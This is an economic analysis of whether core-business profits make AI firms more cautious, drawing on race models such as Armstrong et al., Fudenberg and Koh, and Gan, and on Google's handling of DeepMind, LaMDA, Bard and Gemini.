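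The assumption that launching keeps the rival out matters most for AI, because several labs already sell similar models. Suppose the rival enters anyway, and the firm earns 50 if both sell the new product and 40 if only the rival does. If the rival is certain to enter, launching now gains the firm 10 instead of 80, and the threshold barely rises as the rival's entry becomes more likely. Pre-emption therefore works only if something holds latecomers back, such as a patent, an exclusive contract or customers who dislike switching. If an early launch would let the firm keep 90 even with the rival in the market, the threshold goes back up to 56 percent. People may disagree about whether large AI firms have to hurry because they disagree about how loyal chatbot users are.

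If an accident costs only half the profit, every threshold doubles, and a large firm is more likely than a small one to survive an accident. Arrow wrote that a large corporation with many small research projects "acts as its own insurance company", so it can afford ventures that might fail. He also recognized that insurance weakens incentives, as when a fire policy reduces the owner's motive to prevent fires. Arrow was not writing about dangerous products, but the point applies to them too. Core profits that would support an AI division through a long delay would also support it after a careless launch.

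Accidents can also hurt people with no connection to the firm, and a profit-seeking firm ignores any harm it doesn't pay for. If it owed 300 in compensation on top of its lost profit, it would hold back at an accident risk of 19 percent, even if a rival were certain to launch. Between 19 and 67 percent, the firm launches only because it doesn't have to compensate the people it harms. Such liability works better on rich firms, because a company that has lost all its profit cannot pay 300 unless it has other assets.

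The example changes most when a rival's accident would ruin both firms, perhaps by turning the public and regulators against the whole technology. Suppose the rival would run the same risk q and is certain to launch if the firm holds back. The firm then compares 120 × (1 − q) with 40 × (1 − q) and launches whatever q is, since holding back no longer avoids the danger. AI developers sometimes reason this way when they say that they must build a dangerous technology before somebody less careful does. The reasoning fails if the launch does not keep the rival out. The firm then faces the rival's risk whether or not it launches, so that risk drops out of the comparison and the threshold returns to 20 percent. If the firm launches anyway, the public faces two risky launches instead of one.

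Finally, the new product may not compete with the old one. A cloud company that offers better models, for example, may rent out more computers. Suppose the firm earns 160 from both products, and 110 from the old product alone when a rival sells the new one. The replacement effect then disappears, and a firm with no rival in sight accepts a 38 percent risk. A firm with a rival accepts slightly less. Such a firm hurries because it hopes to grow, so telling it that no competitor is close would not slow it down.

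Arrow's ranking can reverse even when the new product competes with the old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that would sell both products with a newcomer that would sell only the new one, in competition with the old. In its model, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if and only if the new product is of higher quality than the old one. This can happen partly because the monopolist can set both prices together, while the newcomer has to win customers from a competitor that can cut its price.

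### How large was the effect in hard disk drives?

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how strong these forces were in the hard disk drive industry. Manufacturers there moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a manufacturer that launched the smaller drive took sales from its own larger one. He concluded that this loss of existing sales explains at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers.

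An earlier draft, Igami (2013), gives more detail, with slightly different estimates. Across four changes of drive size, only about half of the established firms adopted the next one, and those that did so were roughly two years behind the newcomers. To find out why, Igami estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, what the drives cost to make and how much profit each type of firm earned as the number of competitors changed. He then built a model in which each established firm decides every year whether to leave the industry, carry on or adopt the new drive, knowing that its rivals are making similar decisions.

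He used the model to remove one motive at a time. He measured the gap as the average difference, in percentage points, between the shares of newcomers and established firms that had adopted the new drive. It was 10.3 points in the full model. When he split each established firm into two independent companies, one for old drives and one for new, the gap fell to 5.3 points. When he removed the motive to pre-empt rivals, it widened to 16.5 points. The motive to pre-empt was therefore strong in this industry, but not strong enough to cancel the replacement effect.

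The established firms were slow to adopt the new drive even though their estimated cost of doing so was less than half of what a newcomer paid to enter, though the newcomer's figure includes the cost of setting up the business. When Igami set the two costs equal, the adoption gap grew to 51.7 points.

Pre-emption also made the established firms' adoption uneven over time. In the model, the share adopting each year rose to 37 percent in 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and the established firms that had not yet adopted gave up. Igami also simulated a patent rule, announced in advance, that reserved the new drives for whoever adopted first. Under that rule, seven of the 11 established firms adopted at once in 1981, seven years before the peak in the model without it.

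Hard disk manufacturers had thin profit margins, so the replacement effect does not depend on monopoly profit. The simulation with split companies may also matter for how firms organise AI. If a parent company judges its AI division only on the division's own sales, the division has much less reason to hold back, because nobody there is responsible for the revenue the core business loses.

The comparison with AI safety is limited because a smaller disk drive endangers nobody. The manufacturers held back to protect sales and had no reason to use the extra time for testing. An AI firm that holds back for the same reason may not use the time for testing either. The manufacturers' hesitation also did not keep the new drives off the market, because newcomers were already selling them. The established firms that never adopted the new drives gradually disappeared as demand for the old ones shrank.

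## Does more money make a firm in an AI race safer?

An AI developer decides whether to launch a product and how much danger to accept while building it. Researchers have built models of AI races to study the second decision, and in most of them a catastrophe hurts every firm, including the careful ones.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016, and later authors build on it. In it, several teams compete to develop a powerful AI first. Each team chooses how much safety work to do, and that work slows it down. The winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes a team's capability as the speed its talent, money and other resources would give it without safety precautions. The model also includes "enmity", which is how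 bad teams consider a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety work improves its chance of winning and gives the others a reason to cut theirs. The leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller when more teams are in the race. The outcome also depends on what the teams know about their own strength and position in the race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes this as the main interest of Armstrong and his co-authors.

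In this model, the effect of money depends on who receives it. Money for the leader widens its lead, giving it extra time that it can spend on safety. If the runner-up gets the money instead, the gap closes and both firms come under pressure.

### When extra resources buy safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied the effect of resources in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the "conditional doom risk", the probability of catastrophe once somebody has built AGI.

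When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its budget to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on how many firms are racing. If there are fewer than a critical number, AGI has a positive expected payoff for them, and extra resources reduce the conditional doom risk. If there are more, the expected payoff is negative and extra resources increase the risk. Firms still race in the second case because, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

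A simplified race with invented numbers shows why the effect changes direction there. The formulas are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a share x of them on speed. If a firm wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability d = x². A safe AGI is worth W to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm L. With a yearly discount rate r, each firm's expected payoff is

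U = R·x·[(1 − d)·W − N·d·L] / (r + N·R·x)

and a firm that takes its rivals' choices as given does best when

W − 3d·(W + L) = U

According to the second equation, a firm with better prospects (a higher U) accepts a lower risk d, because it has more to lose by rushing. Extra resources bring the end of the race nearer, which raises U if the square bracket, the expected value of AGI to all the firms together, is positive and lowers U if it is negative. More money therefore makes the firms more careful when the bracket is positive, and more willing to take risks to win when it is negative.

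When the prize and the loss are equal, the cutoff is five firms. The table shows the conditional doom risk at a 5 percent discount rate. Each "base" firm would take 20 years on average to reach AGI alone if it spent everything on speed.

| Number of firms | Base resources | Ten times the resources for every firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 18.0% | 18.3% |

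If the loss from a catastrophe is twice the value of the prize, the cutoff falls to four firms. Nobody knows the cutoff for the real industry, so we can't tell from the number of leading AI developers whether the industry is above or below it.

Profits from search and cloud computing make some developers richer than others, rather than making them all equally richer. If only one of two firms in the simplified race gets ten times the base resources, its risk falls from 14.6 to 7.6 percent, while its rival's rises to 16.4 percent because the rival expects to lose. Overall risk falls to 8.7 percent, since the richer and safer firm usually wins. AGI also arrives after about 6 years on average instead of 26, which gives everyone outside the race much less time to prepare.

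This result agrees with the slack claim that a rich parent makes an AI division more careful, but the reason is different. The rich firm is careful because it will probably win the AI race. It would be just as careful if its money came from investors, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can also get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to caution, and that all the firms may end up better off. But the response can be small. In the simplified race with two firms and base resources, if one firm halves its risk to 7.3 percent, the other reduces its own only from 14.6 to 14.1 percent. A large cash reserve doesn't make such a commitment credible, and may make rivals doubt it, because a rich firm can afford to speed up again.

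### The most reckless firm sets the pace

In Polborn's own model, restraint costs nothing directly but makes a firm's technology weaker. A catastrophe happens if the least restrained firm crosses an unknown danger level. Any firm more restrained than that one lowers its own chance of winning without making anybody safer, so every firm chooses the same level of restraint.

That level depends only on the firm with the highest π, which is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against losing the contest but surviving, so a very cautious competitor has no effect on it. If a small technical advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, all the firms abandon restraint even when they value victory far less than survival.

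Polborn also finds that a third or fourth competitor can make the race safer, although he is one of the authors of the paper in which more firms make it more dangerous. In his own model, a crowded contest leaves each firm with less to gain from taking a little more risk. The pressure towards recklessness is proportional to

π·(N − 1) / (N·(N + π))

If the value of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, the pressure is about a third lower with five firms than with two. However, two is the worst number of rivals only when π is below 1. The other paper gets the opposite result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, each of which must choose between speed and safety. That assumption doesn't fit well when the new firm is another rich technology company that brings its own money.

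### Keeping pace with safety research

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Hassabis works for one of the richest companies in the world and Amodei runs a standalone lab, yet both saw other developers as the obstacle.

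Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without an agreement or government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold.

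A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves, with α larger than β. If both race at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. Pacing along the threshold gives slower growth, g·(α − β), but no danger. For a constant disaster risk λ, pacing together is at least as good for the firms as racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)·(α − β)

If racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing together is worthwhile when the disaster risk is at least 5 percent a year.

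This doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace themselves. The model has three ranges of risk. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Two firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing in this range. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster safety progress and a lower discount rate both favour pacing.

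Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found a similar problem when stopping is permanent and firms learn late that a rival has stopped. If the news arrives slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Large profits don't solve this problem, because rivals can't tell from a firm's accounts whether that firm is training its next model.

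### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure why competing labs would go too fast. His model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power it devotes to making models more capable. A fixed share goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

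In Gan's model, three racing labs each put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. These figures come largely from the model's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as a scenario, not an estimate.

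Labs in the model hurry because they value earlier profits more than later ones, each counts only part of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to win a commercial prize. Gan compares these motives by asking how much a month's delay must improve safety before a lab accepts it. Without the contest for the prize, a lab would accept the delay if it reduced cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over time, by 0.75 percentage points. Racing labs require a reduction of 8.3 points, so the contest accounts for most of what they require.

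The contest's share of the total effect is less certain. If Gan removes the contest before the other distortion, the uncounted danger, that step closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest explains 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal. That average falls to 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

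The result is also partly circular. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, the share he had assumed. If real labs hurry for reasons the model leaves out, such as overconfidence, impatient investors or fear for an advertising business, this method would count those reasons as part of the contest.

Judging by Gan's numbers, restraint may cause less delay than its opponents fear. Halving a lab's research share from the start delays completion only from 18 to 22.1 months, because the lab's computing power keeps growing, so it reaches later stages with more chips. But when one lab alone adopts the slower pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

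Jensen and co-authors (2023), whom Gan cites, studied computing prices and safety subsidies. A parent company's money can act like a lower price, by giving the AI division cheaper computing power for every purpose, or like a subsidy, by paying only for safety work. Gan's calculations show the limits of paying only for safety work. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk under racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Slowing down under the common rule would cut the risk to 4.1 percent without any increase in the safety share.

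### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how 338 participants, playing in pairs, behaved in such a race. In each round, a participant chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

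Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and participants often chose Unsafe even in the 90 percent group. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

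The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. After an opponent had chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of doing so in the next round were about 1.8 times as high. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of the lead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also depended on what the participant had done before. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates link a larger lead to more Unsafe play, not less. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

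A setback in this game affected only one participant, whereas the catastrophe in most AI race models harms everyone. Every pair also had the same payoffs, so the experiment can't show whether a player with more money would have been more careful. The results do suggest that a firm may copy a rival that rushes, even when the danger to itself is very high.

### Adding a business to lose

The formal models barely cover businesses like Google's search advertising or Amazon's cloud. In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, profits depend on the two firms' AI technology, and both firms have the same profit formula. Gan leaves customer services out of the labs' payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* comes closer to including a second business. It mentions that a disaster might threaten "the wider economy that other firms care for", but only as a possible reason for low enmity.

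According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as another year of development would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of losing them all. The paper's profit formula is general enough to include income from a core business, so the rule can show how a second business would change the firm's decision. The table applies the rule to four invented firms that face a disaster risk of 5 percent a year. Each earns 10 from AI, and all but the standalone lab also earn 100 from a core business.

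| Firm | Profit at risk | Gain from another year | Gain as a share | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone lab | 10 | 2 | 20% | Continue |
| AI does not affect the core business | 110 | 2 | 1.8% | Stop |
| AI also protects or enlarges the core business | 110 | 10 | 9.1% | Continue |
| The core business would survive the disaster | 10 | 2 | 20% | Continue |

The second firm behaves as the slack claim predicts, because it has much more to lose than the standalone lab and AI adds little to what it already earns. The third firm behaves as the defence claim predicts, because another year of AI development also preserves or adds 8 in core profit. The defence effect starts to outweigh the slack effect when that amount reaches 3.5, or 3.5 percent of the core business.

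That threshold is low for Alphabet, which has an operating income of about $162 billion a year. At a 5 percent risk of disaster, another year of development would be worth the danger if it permanently added or protected about $8 billion of yearly profit. Managers who thought it would save a tenth of the profit from Google Services would put the gain at nearly twice that. They would stop to protect their core profits only if they believed the risk was very high.

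The fourth firm shows that a core business makes a firm more cautious only if the disaster would destroy that business. If regulators banned chatbots after an accident but left search alone, search profits would only offset some of the loss.

The effect of profits also depends on whether a firm's own caution protects its business. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A worse shared catastrophe enlarges this region, but well-designed private liability, which makes a firm pay for its own unsafe deployment, deters them. By the same reasoning, core profits should restrain Google most when customers, courts or regulators would punish Google alone for an accident, and least when the accident would ruin every firm regardless of who caused it.

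A less careful rival can undo the restraint of even a firm with a core business. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so once a standalone lab takes the lead and keeps advancing, the firm with a core business can't reduce the risk by stopping.

Polborn's ratio π leads to a similar conclusion. In the earlier example, the established firm earns 120 if it wins the new market and 40 if a rival does. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, and a catastrophe would wipe out the 40 the loser still earns, so π is 80/40, or 2. If AI did not threaten the old product, the loser would still earn 100, and π would be 20/100, or 0.2. A threatened core business makes the firm ten times as willing to accept danger. But a lab that earns nothing if it loses has an even higher ratio, because it would have no profit left for a catastrophe to destroy. If such a lab is in the race and cares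 only about profit, it sets the level of restraint for everyone.

The models are also biased against the slack claim because they leave out the risk of running out of money. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so either firm can pause for years without going bankrupt. A real standalone lab might lose its investors during a long pause. A 10 percent yearly chance of failure has the same effect on the lab's calculations as adding 10 percentage points to its discount rate, and in their model a higher discount rate makes pacing harder to sustain. A rich parent removes most of that danger, and income from idle chips may further lower the cost of waiting.

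A firm that can afford to wait may do so to learn from its rivals rather than for safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, but can also make them delay so they can learn from their rivals' experiments. A large company with enough money to catch up later could let a smaller lab release a risky product first and watch what goes wrong. Its own product might then be safer, but the public would already have been exposed to the smaller lab's product.

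## What did Google do before and after ChatGPT?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had its own chatbot and faced no serious threat to its core business, because no rival's chatbot had reached a mass audience. ChatGPT became a serious threat because many people expected it to replace search engines. Search advertising paid for Google's AI research throughout.

### DeepMind on Google's money

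Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for about $500 million. He had turned down a higher offer from Facebook, now Meta. He told Fortune in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that he knew he was in some ways underselling the company, but he wanted Google's computing power. In an interview published in January 2023, he told Time that he also chose Google partly because, unlike Facebook, it had been "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the deal.

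DeepMind's published red lines cover surveillance and weapons. Press reports at the time of the sale also mentioned an independent ethics board, but when Time asked Hassabis whether it existed, he said this was "all confidential". DeepMind does have an internal review committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, that refers disagreements to DeepMind's own executives. Neither company has disclosed what legal power DeepMind would have if Alphabet wanted to cross a red line.

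DeepMind's British accounts give an idea of how long Google was prepared to wait for a return. The figures are in millions of pounds.

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | +113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | +174 |

The first two rows come from Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. The 2019 row comes from CFO, a business publication, and the last two rows come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

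DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion in the first three of these years. Its 2018 accounts listed £1.04 billion of debt, including £883 million owed to its owner, Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 a Google company in Ireland waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest. Alphabet could easily afford this. It now earns the equivalent of DeepMind's 2019 loss in about a day and a half.

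DeepMind's turnover consists of fees that other Google companies pay it for research, so its later profits don't mean that it found outside customers. Google can turn a loss into a profit by paying a higher fee. In 2025 Google still had to assure DeepMind's directors in writing that it would support the company for at least another year. The accounts cover only the British company, so they don't include the full cost of Google's AI division.

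Hassabis considers having the "resources and the time" for deep scientific problems a benefit of belonging to Google. His best example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind used it on all 200 million proteins known to science and gave the results away, and Hassabis later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A company that needed quick profits from its research might have chosen a different project. This is the kind of slack the slack claim describes, but DeepMind used it here for science, and the accounts don't show how much went to safety.

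### The attempt to leave

Hassabis nevertheless tried to get DeepMind out of Google, as Sebastian Mallaby describes in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to the summary of Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for an independent DeepMind. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let it go. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2021 Alphabet ended talks about a separate legal structure that would have prevented any single company from controlling DeepMind's AI.

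Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book probably presents Hassabis's side of the dispute more fully than Google's. According to a LessWrong *Book review*, the biography also describes how Hassabis had earlier hoped to manage the dangers of powerful AI by bringing the best developers together in one team, a hope that ended when OpenAI was founded in 2015.

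The $1 billion Hoffman pledged would have paid for about one year of DeepMind's administration expenses at their 2019 level of £717 million, or about $975 million. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed more investors or a product to sell, as OpenAI did. Hassabis might have gained control over how others used his technology, but he might also have had to start considering revenue.

Because DeepMind stayed within Google, it could spend Google's money for years without earning anything from outside customers, but Google decided how long it could do so. As far as outsiders know, DeepMind had no separate legal structure that would have let it refuse when Google later wanted products quickly.

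### Why did Google keep LaMDA from the public?

Google's own chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google described an early version, called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer then joined De Freitas, and they renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Shazeer had earlier helped develop the Transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

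Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, gives the most detailed account of what followed. The team asked to release Meena, at least in a limited form, and Google's leaders refused. De Freitas and Shazeer pushed to give outside researchers access, add the chatbot to the Google Assistant and demonstrate it publicly. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto and a paper airplane, but the public still could not use it. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to found a startup, Character, although Pichai had personally asked them to stay. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it. ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* takes its title from a later claim by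 Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division.

Google says it held the technology back for safety reasons. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of search, testified at the search monopoly trial that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to give the technology to users because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". Google had an interest in saying so in court. But Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, independently recalled that Google's leaders had rejected Meena long before ChatGPT existed, on the grounds that it didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

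These worries were about false or offensive answers, not about AI escaping human control, and they had some basis. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

The evidence that reputation was a motive is more direct. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees at a December 2022 meeting that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes this from a CNBC report on the meeting.

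Protecting users and protecting Google's reputation usually require the same decision, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms the user and embarrasses Google. The cancelled release of 2022 may be an exception. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and he says that Google dropped the release after this caused controversy inside the company. A false claim of sentience is awkward for Google but doesn't make the chatbot more dangerous to users. Lemoine is not a neutral witness, because Google fired him after he published his conversations with LaMDA.

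The third explanation is that a good chatbot would have damaged search advertising, which brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that if Google answers a question in a few sentences, the user has less reason to click on an advertisement. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, said that if Google gave the perfect answer to every query, "you won't click on any ads." This is called the replacement effect, because Google would have replaced a product that earned a great deal with one that earned little or nothing.

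Protecting advertising revenue is a plausible motive for withholding LaMDA, but the evidence that Google acted on it is weaker. Awadallah was running a startup that competed with Google. Current and former employees said executives worried that public demonstrations could harm Google's reputation as well as its search advertising business, a broader concern than losing clicks. None of these reports quotes a Google executive or document giving lost advertising as the reason for withholding LaMDA.

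The Justice Department tried to prove this theory at the trial by arguing that Google could not have launched AI tools so soon after Microsoft entered the race unless it had been holding them back. The department had an interest too, because it needed to show harm to consumers. The argument also depends on the product having been ready. Google's first demonstration of its public chatbot in 2023 contained a factual error, which fits Raghavan's account just as well. Google may have been able to move quickly because it had started to accept faults that it would have rejected a year earlier.

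Reputation is the best-supported of the three explanations. Google's core business depended on people trusting its search results, so a chatbot that invented answers was a greater risk to Google than to a new company. On this reading, search profits did restrain Google before ChatGPT, mainly because Google feared losing them and only secondarily because they meant it could afford to wait. That fear would restrain a company only while releasing a chatbot looked more dangerous to its core business than withholding it.

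Like Google, the standalone lab OpenAI held back. It initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text.

### The alarm and the launch of Bard

Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release. 9to5Google (2022) reported that at a December meeting, employees worried about falling behind when Google already had similar technology, and Dean acknowledged that ChatGPT met a real need. That month, management declared a "code red". One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future, and Pichai redirected many groups to respond. Staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments moved to developing and releasing AI products. Some of the Trust and Safety staff may have continued to do safety work on those products, so the transfer doesn't prove that Google reduced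 its checks.

Google planned more direct changes to its checks, according to a company presentation that the New York Times saw in January 2023. A "Green Lane" would push the employees who reviewed AI for fairness and ethics to approve products faster. Teams developing AI would get ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The presentation also included plans for more than 20 new products and a version of search with chatbot features that year, as Slashdot relayed.

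Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He was a rival and had just released the product that caused the alarm, but the word is hard to read differently next to a plan for faster approvals. The presentation sets out intentions but doesn't show which tests Google shortened or dropped.

Google announced its public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google gave another demonstration in Paris on 8 February. Both companies' demonstrations contained factual errors. Mollman (2023) described Bard's as "demoralizing" for Google's staff, and Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* said the "rushed" debut had caused a "significant reputational hit" to Google. Google had predicted this kind of damage when it withheld LaMDA, but it now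 accepted the risk.

Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard "even if it wasn't perfect". It also said that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. Both statements can be true, but the improvement had been gradual, and Google's decision to release Bard was sudden, coming within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

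Google remained more careful with search than with its chatbot. It released the chatbot to the public in March 2023, but in October 2023 users in the United States, India and Japan still had to opt in to the AI version of search, which carried a warning about its limitations. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified that it would be "risky" to turn over the whole ranking of results to large models. Search was the product that earned the money, so this greater care is what one would expect if fear for the core business was behind both Google's earlier caution and its later hurry.

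### A research laboratory becomes an engine room

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. He told Fortune that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. The merged division could concentrate its staff and chips on one family of models, Gemini.

Hassabis is proud of bringing back a "shipping culture", which he described as taking calculated risks and "shipping things fast" while being thoughtful and rigorous about what Google releases. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, contrasted this with the years when DeepMind was under no pressure to contribute to Google's profits. Google took a year to eighteen months to rebuild its systems so that a new model could quickly reach search, YouTube and other products. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had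 declared a code red in response to Gemini.

The faster schedule led to a dispute over safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, some weeks before it published a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. A group of British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a promise that AI companies had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that the first version had been experimental. The delay meant that outsiders couldn't check the tests while people were already using the model, though it doesn't prove that Google skipped them.

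By autumn 2026 Google had announced Gemini 4, with access restricted at first. Google therefore still limited at least one release after ChatGPT prompted it to move faster.

### Has AI hurt search?

Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, Google's search business is larger than ever. TheWrap reported that Google's "Search & other" revenue was $63 billion for July to September 2026, about 12 percent more than a year earlier. The number of searches also grew at its fastest rate in five years.

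Citing the quarterly filing, Rijo reports that people clicked on advertisements 8 percent more often than a year before, and that advertisers paid 4 percent more per click on average. Together these account for the 12 percent rise in revenue, since 1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12. Clicks rose 11 percent over the first nine months of the year, which implies that their growth slowed from 12 to 13 percent in the first half to 8 percent in the third quarter.

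These totals can't show whether AI answers reduce clicks on advertisements, because people may also be searching more. If the number of searches rose by 15 percent, an 8 percent rise in clicks would mean about 6 percent fewer clicks per search, even though revenue also rose. If searches rose by only 5 percent, clicks per search would have increased. The click figure is also an imperfect measure of search because it includes clicks on advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store.

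Other websites may be bearing some of the loss. Google also sells advertising on partners' sites and apps, and the number of advertisements it showed there fell by 14 percent. The website part of that business shrank while the mobile app part grew. Publishers have long feared that AI answers would keep readers from visiting their sites, which would reduce the number of advertisements shown there. The fall could also have other causes, such as changes in which partners use Google. Prices on the partner network rose by 14 percent, so Google lost little revenue.

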